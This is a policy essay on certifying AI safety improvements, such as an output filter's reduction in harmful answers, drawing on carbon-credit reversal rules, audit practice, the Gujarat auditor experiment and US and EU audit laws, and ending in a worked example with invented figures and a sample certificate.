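Carbon stored by a forest project can be lost later, for example in a fire. UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, a standard in force since October 2025 for the new carbon scheme under the Paris Agreement, calls a loss of credited carbon a reversal. It measures the reversal by comparing the change in the project's forest with the baseline, which is the change expected without the project. If the project's forest loses 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a period when the baseline loss is 20,000, the reversal is 30,000 tonnes.

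Monitoring has to continue after a carbon project stops earning credits. In Carbon Pulse's *Carbon Market Integrity*, people involved in drafting the standard explain that monitoring may stop only when the risk of reversal is fully dealt with or negligible. Under the standard, "negligible" is judged over 100 years. But the Carbon Mechanisms Review (2025) points out that the standard leaves the length of monitoring and the design of the reserve to later rules.

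California has had such a reserve for years. Its forest scheme promises that carbon will stay stored for 100 years and backs this with a buffer pool, a shared stock of credits that project owners can't sell. Under the 2015 rules, each project contributes between 8.7 and 19.2 per cent of its credits, including 2 to 4 per cent for wildfire and 3 per cent for disease and insects. The regulator cancels one credit from the pool for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fire releases, and the credits already sold remain valid.

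There is strong evidence that the pool is too small. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* examined the 31 million credits that projects had contributed by January 2022. Fires in six projects had used up nearly a fifth of them in less than ten years. That is at least 95 per cent of the share meant to cover fire for a century, although the researchers had to estimate four of the six losses. Sudden oak death, a tree disease, could by itself use up the whole share for disease and insects. The regulator can draw on the whole pool for any natural loss, so the pool was far from empty, but it can last only if the other shares prove larger than needed. The researchers knew of no explicit analysis that justified the contribution rates.

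The pool has since shrunk further, by more than 3.4 million credits in one quarter and 0.97 million in the next, according to *California’s shrinking buffer pool* (Badgley, 2024). *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (Wu, Badgley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pool is too small by a factor of 6.3 on average (range 2.2 to 8.0). If that factor applied evenly, a project that now contributes 8 per cent of its credits for natural risks would have to contribute about 50 per cent.

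One cause is that past fires are a poor guide to future ones. According to UC Santa Barbara, Wu and colleagues expect a wildfire reversal in 10 per cent of the country, or 33 per cent when they include climate change. The 2022 and 2026 studies aren't fully independent because they share authors, but the officially recorded falls in the pool don't depend on any model. In the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks*, Danny Cullenward, who worked on the 2026 study and sits on the Paris scheme's expert panel, describes a draft tool that would base contributions on measured risks in each region.

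Even a large enough pool wouldn't cover credits that were miscalculated from the start. *Embracing imperfection* notes that no reserve exists for them. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimated the excess at 30 million tonnes, more than the 24.6 million credits then in the state's pool.

The Paris scheme also uses repayment. The pool covers losses that the owner couldn't prevent, but an owner who causes an avoidable loss, for example by logging the forest, has to refill the pool. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW recommendations on CMA further guidance to 6.4SBM* (2024) asks the scheme to exclude owners who don't refill it. The campaign group also suggests a final deadline for monitoring reports, after which the scheme could treat all of a project's credits as reversed. That would be a good rule, because otherwise an owner with bad news has an incentive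 not to report it.

### Expiry, re-testing and withdrawal for AI

When a filter stops working, only its future benefit is lost. The harmful answers it already prevented remain prevented, unless it had merely delayed an attacker who later succeeds. This differs from a forest credited for storing carbon, where a fire returns the credited carbon to the air.

A shared reserve would therefore have limited use for AI. It works best when losses don't happen all at once, but one new jailbreak may defeat many companies' filters in the same week, and credits cannot undo an injury. Repayment makes sense where a company received money for the improvement. In the table above, a company that was paid to prevent 720 harmful answers prevented only 390, so it should return about 46 per cent of the payment.

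An expiry date deals with fading more directly. If the filter loses a constant share of its effect each month, the certificate should run for no longer than

**months = ln(measured improvement ÷ required improvement) ÷ −ln(1 − monthly loss)**

Suppose a filter must prevent at least 1 harmful answer per 1,000 conversations, and the cautious estimate at launch is that it prevents 1.2. If the filter loses 2 per cent of its effect a month, the certificate can last about nine months, but if it loses 5 per cent a month, the certificate can last only three and a half. Nobody knows how fast a new filter will lose its effect, so its first certificate should be short. The certifier can make the next one longer if repeated tests show little loss.

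Some changes should trigger a new test before the expiry date, and the EU code already lists them. A company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, changes in use or integration, serious incidents and near misses. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change.

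The code also requires companies to consider the probability that their safety measures' effectiveness will change when they test those measures. The safety margin they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable must allow for people circumventing or disabling the measures, and the report must describe foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would fail. However, the code doesn't specify how much loss of effect is too much.

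The timetable also has a gap, because a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. In the jailbreak study, the detector got worse because the attacks changed, which can happen while the model stays the same. The general duty to update would still apply if the company noticed the decline, so monitoring after release is very important. The code requires this monitoring and suggests methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws and searches of public forums. For the certificate, the company should also rerun the original comparison each month with new attacks, because user complaints can't be used to measure how much harm the filter still prevents.

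If the improvement falls below the requirement, the certifier should withdraw the certificate and tell the hospital, but the company should usually leave the filter on, since a weak filter may still be better than none. If a measure has begun to cause harm, the company may have to remove it. Removing a filter is easy, but undoing training requires a copy of the model saved beforehand, so the certifier should check that one exists before issuing the certificate. If the risk from the whole model has become unacceptable, the EU code requires the company to take whatever steps are needed before it continues, such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

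## Verifying and auditing the claim

A certifier will withdraw a certificate only if someone finds that the improvement is smaller than the company claimed, and the people best placed to find this out usually work for the company. An outside auditor can make up for that, but only if the auditor has enough access and little to lose from an unwelcome finding.

Suppose the company claims that its filter cuts the share of dangerous requests that get real help from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The company tested 10,000 requests with the filter off and again with it on. The hospital won't buy the assistant until an auditor has checked the claim.

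### The audit in order

The auditor's work should begin before the test. The company writes down the claim, the two versions of the system it will compare, the measures of harm, the grader and the calculation, and gives the auditor a dated copy. The auditor can then see any changes the company later makes to the plan. Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution in their laboratory trial.

The claim also has to describe the conditions of use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without such a description, because the model has too many possible uses and each brings its own risks. The paper borrows a solution from automated driving, where developers define the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. For the hospital's assistant, the conditions might be that it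 answers patients' health questions in English or Polish and has no access to email. If the hospital later gives it access to email, the audit no longer covers what the assistant does.

Next, the auditor obtains both versions of the assistant and checks that the filtered one is the version patients use. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can compare the hash of the tested version with the hash of the one in service, and send some of the test requests from an ordinary customer account in case the company's servers run something else. The auditor also compares the unfiltered version with the company's previous model without its filter. If the new one is much easier to misuse, the company may have skimped on its safety training.

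The auditor then reruns the tests on 500 of the original requests, chosen at random. About 100 should get real help without the filter and 25 with it. If the filter let through 10 per cent, about 50 would get real help with it, and the auditor would almost certainly notice. The auditor can't distinguish 5 per cent from 6 with a sample this small, but can detect a large exaggeration. The auditor should also write new requests, because the company may have tuned the filter to its own test.

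Random samples can miss some faults. As Khlaaf explains, hardware parts fail at random, but software failures are systematic, so the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. A filter that can't process Polish will miss nearly every dangerous request in Polish, and a sample with only three such requests may not reveal the fault. The auditor should therefore deliberately choose part of the sample from requests on which the filter seems most likely to fail.

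The company's logs show how many times it ran the test. If each run has a margin of error of 3 percentage points and the company reports only the best of six, it will overstate the filter's effect by about 2 points on average. A company could delete unfavorable runs from its logs, but each run uses computing power, so the auditor can check the logs against records of computer use.

The auditor also has to check the grading. Suppose the filter really let through 7 per cent of the requests, and the company's grader reduced this to 5 per cent by wrongly marking 200 of the 10,000 answers as harmless. The chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains at least one of these mistakes is

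**1 − 0.98ⁿ**

With 150 answers, the chance is 95 per cent. One mistake is a good reason to read a larger sample, though it doesn't show how many others there are or whether anyone made them on purpose.

The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also lists many of these checks among its examples of how a company can show that an evaluation is sound. They include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, graders who don't know which version they are marking, and precautions against training the model on the test questions.

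After checking the figures in the company's report, the auditor looks for any that are missing. Suppose the plan listed twelve metrics and the report contains ten, leaving out wrongful refusals and harmful answers in Polish. The filter may have made both worse. The omission could also be innocent, for example if the grader didn't work in Polish, but the auditor should calculate the missing results from the stored answers if possible. The auditor should also compare the definitions in the plan and the report, since a company can keep the heading "severe harm" and count fewer things under it.

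The auditor tries a sample of blocked requests on the company's other products and looks for new accounts opened by blocked users, to check whether the safety claim omits misuse that has moved elsewhere. The auditor can't see competitors' records, but can check that the company assumes that blocked users switch to competitors at the same rate in this claim as when it argues for weaker safeguards.

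Finally, the auditor states how much confidence the work supports. Accountants commonly distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong, from reasonable assurance, in which the auditor has done enough work to give a positive opinion that the claim is right. For the filter, reading the company's documents and regrading 150 answers might support limited assurance, but reasonable assurance would require running both versions. Limited assurance has the same weakness as "no evidence that it is worse", because an auditor who checks less is less likely to find a problem. The certificate should therefore give the level of assurance and list anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.

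### Records and access

The procedure works only if the company has kept the evidence and lets the auditor use it.

| What the company keeps | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The dated claim and plan, with every later change | A copy that the company couldn't alter |
| Working copies of both versions, with their filters, instructions and tools | Permission to run both, including the one without the filter |
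| Every test request, answer and grade | The answers themselves, as well as the totals |
| A log of all test runs, including abandoned ones | The log and the records of computer use |
| The grader's instructions and known error rates | The grader itself, and people to check its work |
| A history of which version served users, and when | An ordinary customer account for spot checks |
| Refusals, complaints and incidents across all products | Samples without users' identifying details |

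The EU code requires companies to keep certain records for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Commission's list of these records covers detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The list does not include a working copy of the model, so an auditor who returns after three years could have a detailed description of the baseline but be unable to test it.

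Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, because a version of the system without safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands and the test records may contain trade secrets. Illinois's new audit law lets a company restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits are reasonable for the most sensitive material, but an auditor who leaves with no notes can't later show how they reached their conclusion. The auditor could solve this by leaving a full, sealed set of working papers with the regulator.

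### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still prefer not to find problems. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system:

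- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

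The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the plants differed from one another), and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. So better auditing reduced the harm as well as correcting the records, presumably because plants expected the regulator to act on an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Repeating a smoke measurement is also easier than regrading a conversation about medicines. The result of a back-check on an AI audit would sometimes differ from the auditor's even when the auditor had done nothing wrong, and a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate fairly. Even so, the effect is large enough to make it hard to defend letting a company pick its own auditor.

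In carbon crediting, a project's developer generally hires and pays a verifier from the registry's approved list. The registry supervises verifiers to some extent, since it can reject a report or remove a verifier from the list. But the projects that Probst and colleagues studied had passed verification, and most of their credits did not represent real emission reductions.

Some of that comes from the registries' rules rather than the verifiers' fees. If the rules allow an inflated baseline, an honest verifier has to approve a project that uses one. Random assignment and central payment would make verifiers more willing to report violations, but they wouldn't improve the rules. An AI certificate could have either problem. The auditor might be afraid to fail the filter, or might correctly pass it under a requirement that any filter would meet.

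American states have recently passed laws that forbid AI companies to make an auditor's pay depend on the result. This is necessary, but an auditor who gives a bad report can still lose the next contract. If a company pays $200,000 a year and usually keeps an auditor for five years, a bad report in the first year could cost the auditor $800,000 in later fees. To remove the incentive to report favorably, a certification body could collect the fees, assign auditors at random from a qualified list and pay for back-checks on perhaps one audit in ten. With only a few large developers and a few competent auditors, the same auditors would often be assigned to the same developers, but the developers wouldn't be choosing them.

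### American and European audit rules

Illinois has the strictest audit requirement in the United States. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors. The law covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must have a yearly audit by someone who has employed or contracted with specialists in the safety of such models. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

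The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits.

The audit tests compliance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the senate-passed version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*), a company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company reviews whether its mitigations are adequate, but the bill doesn't specify how much they must reduce the risk. A company can therefore pass by promising a weak filter and installing it. Khlaaf makes a related point about engineered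 systems, which can meet their specifications and still hurt people.

A compliance audit could still catch a company that tested one filter and released another, if the company had promised in its framework to test what it released. But the penalty may not worry the company much. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for later violations.

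California regulates the auditors but leaves audits voluntary. According to the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, the state agency must consider whether an auditor is free from the assessed company's control before designating it as an independent verification organization. The company may pay the auditor at reasonable market rates. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor over matters such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

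The companion law is stricter about who may do the work. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting these audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Dropping that rule was a mistake, because auditors who hope the company will soon hire them have a reason to be lenient.

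Both Californian laws cover compliance audits. An earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could perhaps have required an improvement over a baseline. The final law leaves these assessments out.

The EU code goes further into the safety of the model itself. Companies that sign it must bring in independent external evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apart from the exemption for similarly safe models, a company is excused if it can't find any evaluators despite reasonable efforts. If auditors are as scarce as Latham & Watkins expect, companies may use that exception often.

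Evaluators who take part should get access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They could use that version to compare the model with and without its safeguards, as a certificate requires. After release, companies must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that companies must publish how they choose these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days.

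The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It doesn't specify how much income from the company amounts to financial dependence. An evaluator that gets 60 per cent of its income from one company is surely dependent on it, but dependence is less obvious at 10 per cent.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers that include ordering a model's recall and would let its own evaluators compare a model with and without a safety measure. The code requires an assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether the mitigations work, but it does not require a stated improvement.

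In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the signatories promised to hire external auditors, presumably to check their internal controls. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could see abandoned test runs and last-minute changes that a visiting auditor would miss. The promise would be worth more if someone other than the company chose the evaluators and the company couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

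| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | What the outsider checks | Does it require an improvement over a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for the largest developers from 2028 | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | No |
| EU code | For companies that sign, with exceptions | Risks and the effect of mitigations | No, though evaluators can get the version needed to measure one |
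| White House accord | No | Probably internal controls | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Depends on the terms of access | None announced |

### Private certifiers with legal protection

California's system gives companies little reason to volunteer for an audit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving them a strong incentive. A government commission would license several private certifiers, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could join any certifier, which would then audit it once a year.

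In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for damages when users caused harm by misusing its model. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of the model. Ball also suggests a weaker version, in which a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

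Ball thinks courts are poorly suited to writing the first rules for AI, because judges and juries have no special knowledge of it and the first cases will arise by chance. He wants several certifiers so that they can experiment with different methods and keep costs down. He also expects a specialist certifier to know more about a developer's work than a government department would.

Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that want customers would then lower their standards, much as auditors in Gujarat reported what the plants wanted. To deter this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier it finds negligent, and every developer that certifier covers would lose its protection. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because another customer's disaster could expose it to lawsuits.

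Whether this works depends on how likely developers think revocation is. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing the protection would cost the developer $200 million. The threat works only if the developer expects at least a 5 per cent chance of revocation each year. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, so the chance may be below 5 per cent until something terrible happens. The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier that certifies half the industry, since most of the developers who lost their protection would have done nothing wrong.

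Under the proposal, the commission would also audit each certifier periodically before renewing its licence, and could discover lax work before it led to harm. Developers' desire for a good reputation with business customers would help too, but a customer such as a hospital can't easily tell a strict certifier from a lenient one if both issue certificates with the same legal effect.

Ball's certificates would show that a developer meets its certifier's standards, but under his proposal those standards need not include an improvement over a baseline. He suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by results, such as the number of injuries linked to the models they cover. That would be useful, but the injury count would also need a baseline, because a certifier that covers the most popular assistant would probably have the most injuries even if it were the strictest.

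California considered a similar approach in SB 813. A state senate analysis names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version could have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits. The final law does not go that far, which seems the better choice while nobody knows how strict the auditors will be, because full protection would take away a victim's claim on the basis of an untested certificate.

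If lawmakers adopt Ball's plan, they could apply the main lesson from Gujarat and still keep competition between certifiers. Developers would still choose whose standards to follow, but the commission would set a minimum for those standards, collect the audit fees, and randomly choose who audits each developer and who repeats a sample of the tests. Certifiers could still attract customers with cheaper or cleverer methods, but the people checking the filter would no longer lose work by failing it.

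## Working one case from data to decision

Even when the auditor finds nothing wrong with the company's figures, the certifier has to decide what conclusion they justify. The case below works through that decision for the chat assistant's output filter, from raw figures to verdict. All figures are invented, and rates are given as severe responses per 100,000 conversations.

In the three months before the company added the filter, the rate was 50. The company then gave the filter to a random half of its users for a three-month trial. Testers graded one conversation from each of 1.37 million users in each group and found a rate of 42 without the filter and 28 with it. The company and the certifier had agreed beforehand on a required margin of 20 per cent of the concurrent baseline. With a baseline of 42, the margin is 8.4.

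### From 44 per cent to 13 per cent

| Comparison | Calculation | Improvement | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 50 − 28 | 22 | 44% |
| Against the concurrent group | 42 − 28 | 14 | 33% |
| Net of displaced and new harm | 14 − 3 − 1 | 10 | 24% |
| Net, at the lower end of the 95% range | 14 − 4.4 − 4 | 5.6 | 13% |
| *Required margin* | 20% of 42 | 8.4 | 20% |

The rate fell by 8 per cent even among users without the filter, perhaps because the company had updated the model. So the company can't credit the filter with the whole 44 per cent fall it would like to advertise.

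The certifier puts displaced harm at 3, assuming that about a fifth of the prevented harm happens through other products instead. Wrongful refusals add 1 to the rate, because there are about 1,000 of them per 100,000 conversations and clinicians estimate that one in 1,000 leads to equally severe harm.

The last step is to account for chance. The testers found about 575 severe responses without the filter and 384 with it, so the reduction of 14 could be 4.4 higher or lower. The best estimate of the net improvement, 10, is above the required margin, but the lower end of the range, 5.6, is below it.

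The company had planned the trial to show a reduction of more than 20 per cent within the assistant, and the trial did so, since even 14 − 4.4 is more than 8.4. But the company hadn't allowed for the 4 that the certifier would subtract. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would need about 17 million conversations per group, more than 12 times as many as in the trial, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a net improvement above the margin.

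Even the 13 per cent is too optimistic, because the calculation treats displaced and new harm as known. Nobody followed the blocked users to other companies' products. If they got a third of the prevented harm elsewhere instead of a fifth, the best estimate itself would drop just below the margin. If displaced harm could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 6, new harm from 0 to 2, and the errors are independent, the range around the net improvement widens to

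**√(4.4² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 5.4 on either side**

The lower end is then 4.6, or 11 per cent of the baseline.

### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a month. Without the filter, it would give 420 severe responses. With the filter, it would give 32, including displaced and new harm. The third row below combines the growth in the second row with a loss of the filter's effect.

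| Condition | Conversations a month | Harm per 100,000 | Severe cases a month | Change from 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 1.0 million | 32 | 320 | −24% |
| Use grows by 30 per cent | 1.3 million | 32 | 416 | −1% |
| The net effect then halves within a year | 1.3 million | 37 | 481 | +15% |
| A law already required the filter | 1.0 million | 32 | 320 | −24%, but no credit |

When use grows by 30 per cent, total harm is almost back to its original level. If use would have grown anyway, the filter still prevents 130 cases a month. A regulator with a ceiling of 400 cases a month would have to act either way.

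If the net effect then halves, total harm exceeds the original baseline, even though the filter still prevents 65 cases a month. The certificate would be wrong long before the end of the year. An effect that halves in a year shrinks by about 5.6 per cent a month, so the best estimate would fall from 10 to the required 8.4 in three months.

If a law already required the filter, the filter fails the legal requirement test and earns no credit, though the hospital can still use the result. The certifier would have to check exactly what the law requires. For example, SB 1119, a California law signed in September 2026, adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A chatbot operator could earn credit only for protections that go beyond what SB 1119 requires.

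### The chance of a wrong decision

Laboratories that check scales and speed cameras often get results too close to the limit to be sure whether a device passes. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, treats this as a question of probability. If we count only chance variation in the trial, the filter has about a 24 per cent probability of missing the 8.4 margin. With the wider range, that probability rises to about 28 per cent.

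The guide calls the risk of accepting something that fails the requirement the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting something that meets it the producer's risk. How to balance them is a policy decision that depends on the consequences. On expected cost alone, the certifier should refuse the 20 per cent claim if

**chance of missing the margin × cost of wrongly certifying > chance of meeting it × cost of wrongly refusing**

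With probabilities of 28 and 72 per cent, that means refusing if a wrong certificate would be more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal. For a filter against severe harm, it probably would be, because a wrong certificate might lead the hospital to reduce its own checks and other companies to demand the same leniency.

ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditors, includes a rule with four outcomes. The rule sets a guard band, a margin on each side of the limit that is often as wide as the measurement uncertainty. With a guard band of 4.4, the filter would pass with a net improvement above 12.8, get a "conditional pass" between 8.4 and 12.8, get a "conditional fail" between 4 and 8.4, and fail below 4.

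At 10, the filter gets a conditional pass. Close to the limit, the chance that such a pass is wrong can approach 50 per cent. ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring, because the same result can pass under one guard band and fail under another. But agreeing on the categories doesn't settle what to do with a result in the middle, and BSI's *statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* expressly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

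### Three possible decisions

| Decision | How it could be wrong | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse any certificate | The filter does reduce harm | The hospital may choose a less protected assistant, and the company has less reason to keep the filter |
| Certify a smaller improvement | The filter meets the full margin, or buyers mistake the certificate for a full pass | The company loses a reward it earned, or buyers rely on an improvement nobody has shown |
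| Certify the 20 per cent margin for a limited time, with monitoring | The filter misses the margin | Buyers rely on a false claim until it expires, or longer if the certifier extends it |

Refusing certification outright would disregard good evidence that the filter helps. On these figures, the chance that it brings no net improvement is below one in 1,000. If the company responded by switching the filter off, there would be about 100 more severe cases a month.

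European medical device law, as reproduced in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 – 60) Classification and conformity assessment*, offers a precedent for certifying a smaller improvement. It lets certifiers restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients or require follow-up studies. For the filter, a smaller net improvement is the better claim. The company would prefer "more than 20 per cent fewer severe responses", which is true of the assistant's own conversations but leaves out the displaced and new harm. The company and the certifier should agree on the fallback claim before the trial, or the company will argue for whichever wording sounds most impressive.

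Germany has tried limited-time approval on a large scale. Since 2020 its medical device regulator has listed some health apps provisionally, and public health insurers pay for them while the manufacturers gather evidence. Strauch and Broich (2025), in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen aus regulatorischer Sicht*, explain that a manufacturer must first use early data to make a plausible case that a further study will succeed within a year. The regulator can extend the deadline to two years. Higher-risk apps can't use the provisional route.

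Of 60 apps listed provisionally by the end of 2025, 34 had become permanent, about a fifth of them with a narrower scope, according to the insurers' association GKV-Spitzenverband (2026). The regulator had removed 16 because their manufacturers couldn't prove a benefit, and 10 were still on trial. Of the 50 apps with a final decision, insurers had therefore paid for nearly a third without ever getting that proof.

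The trials also tended to run long. *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track*, which uses data to mid-2024, found that most of the apps that became permanent took well over a year, and a third took two. Some apps have stayed on trial past the two-year limit, sometimes because of lawsuits. Manufacturers set their own prices at first, most recently €544 on average, compared with €227 after negotiation. Insurers have a claim to some of the difference, but several manufacturers have become insolvent. GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing. The manufacturers' association BVMed, in its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-GKV-Bericht 2025*, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and asks whether some requirements are opaque or too high.

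Provisional approval makes most sense when the trial period is long enough to settle the doubt, but the filter's is too short. At the pace of the first trial, collecting 17 million conversations per group would take about three years. Better evidence about displacement could come sooner, but the filter would pass only if displaced harm turned out to be almost zero. A provisional certificate for the full 20 per cent would therefore probably expire before the doubt was settled, and the company would ask for an extension.

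The best decision is to refuse the 20 per cent claim and certify a smaller net improvement for six months, with monitoring. The lower end of the wider range is 4.6 per 100,000. If the effect halves within a year, that falls to about 3.3 after six months, so the certifier can defend a claim of at least 3. This is 7 per cent of the baseline, far below the advertised 44 per cent. The certificate should also give the best estimate of 10 per 100,000, so that the hospital doesn't mistake a cautious minimum for the expected result.

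A six-month term is short by legal standards. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates for high-risk AI systems can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and can be extended only after a new assessment. A filter that loses half its effectiveness every year would retain about 6 per cent of it after four years.

### Wording for the certificate

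The laboratory standard that ILAC explains requires a statement of conformity to identify the results it covers, the specification and the decision rule. California's AB 1405 requires AI audit reports to describe the audit's scope, results and limitations and to include a signed and dated statement, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that auditors should state how much confidence their work supports, and that verification should update automatically when a system changes. A certificate for the filter could combine these elements as follows.

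> **Certificate of safety improvement**
>
> **Claim.** Filter 2.1 reduces severe harm from Assistant 5 by at least 3 cases per 100,000 conversations, after subtracting displaced harm and harm from wrongful refusals. We do not certify the 20 per cent improvement for which the company applied.
>
> **Baseline.** Assistant 5 without the filter, which a random half of users received during the same period. Its rate was 42 severe responses per 100,000 conversations.
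>
> **Unit.** Cases of severe harm per 100,000 conversations, using the definition of "severe" that we and the company agreed on 4 January 2027.
>
> **Boundary.** We counted harm from the assistant's answers in English and Polish, from wrongful refusals, and from blocked users who turn to other products. The assistant had no access to email. We did not assess catastrophic misuse.
>
> **Period.** The trial ran from 1 February to 30 April 2027.
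>
> **Uncertainty.** Our best estimate of the net improvement is 10 per 100,000, with an approximate 95 per cent range of 4.6 to 15.4. The range includes our estimates of displaced harm (3, range 0 to 6) and new harm (1, range 0 to 2).
>
> **Decision rule.** We agreed before the trial to certify the lower end of the range, reduced to allow for the filter losing half its effect within a year.
>
> **Assurance.** We give reasonable assurance of the trial results, because we reran a sample on both versions. We give only limited assurance of the estimate of displaced harm, because we had no access to competitors' records.
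>
> **Limits of use.** This certificate does not establish that the assistant is safe enough for any particular purpose, and does not entitle the company to credit for an additional improvement. Total harm may rise if use grows.
>
> **Monitoring and expiry.** This certificate expires on 31 October 2027. The company must test the filter every month against new attacks. The certificate lapses earlier if the company changes the model, filter, languages or tools, or if the filter blocks less than 70 per cent of the share of severe responses that it blocked in April 2027.
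>
> *Signed and dated by the certifier*
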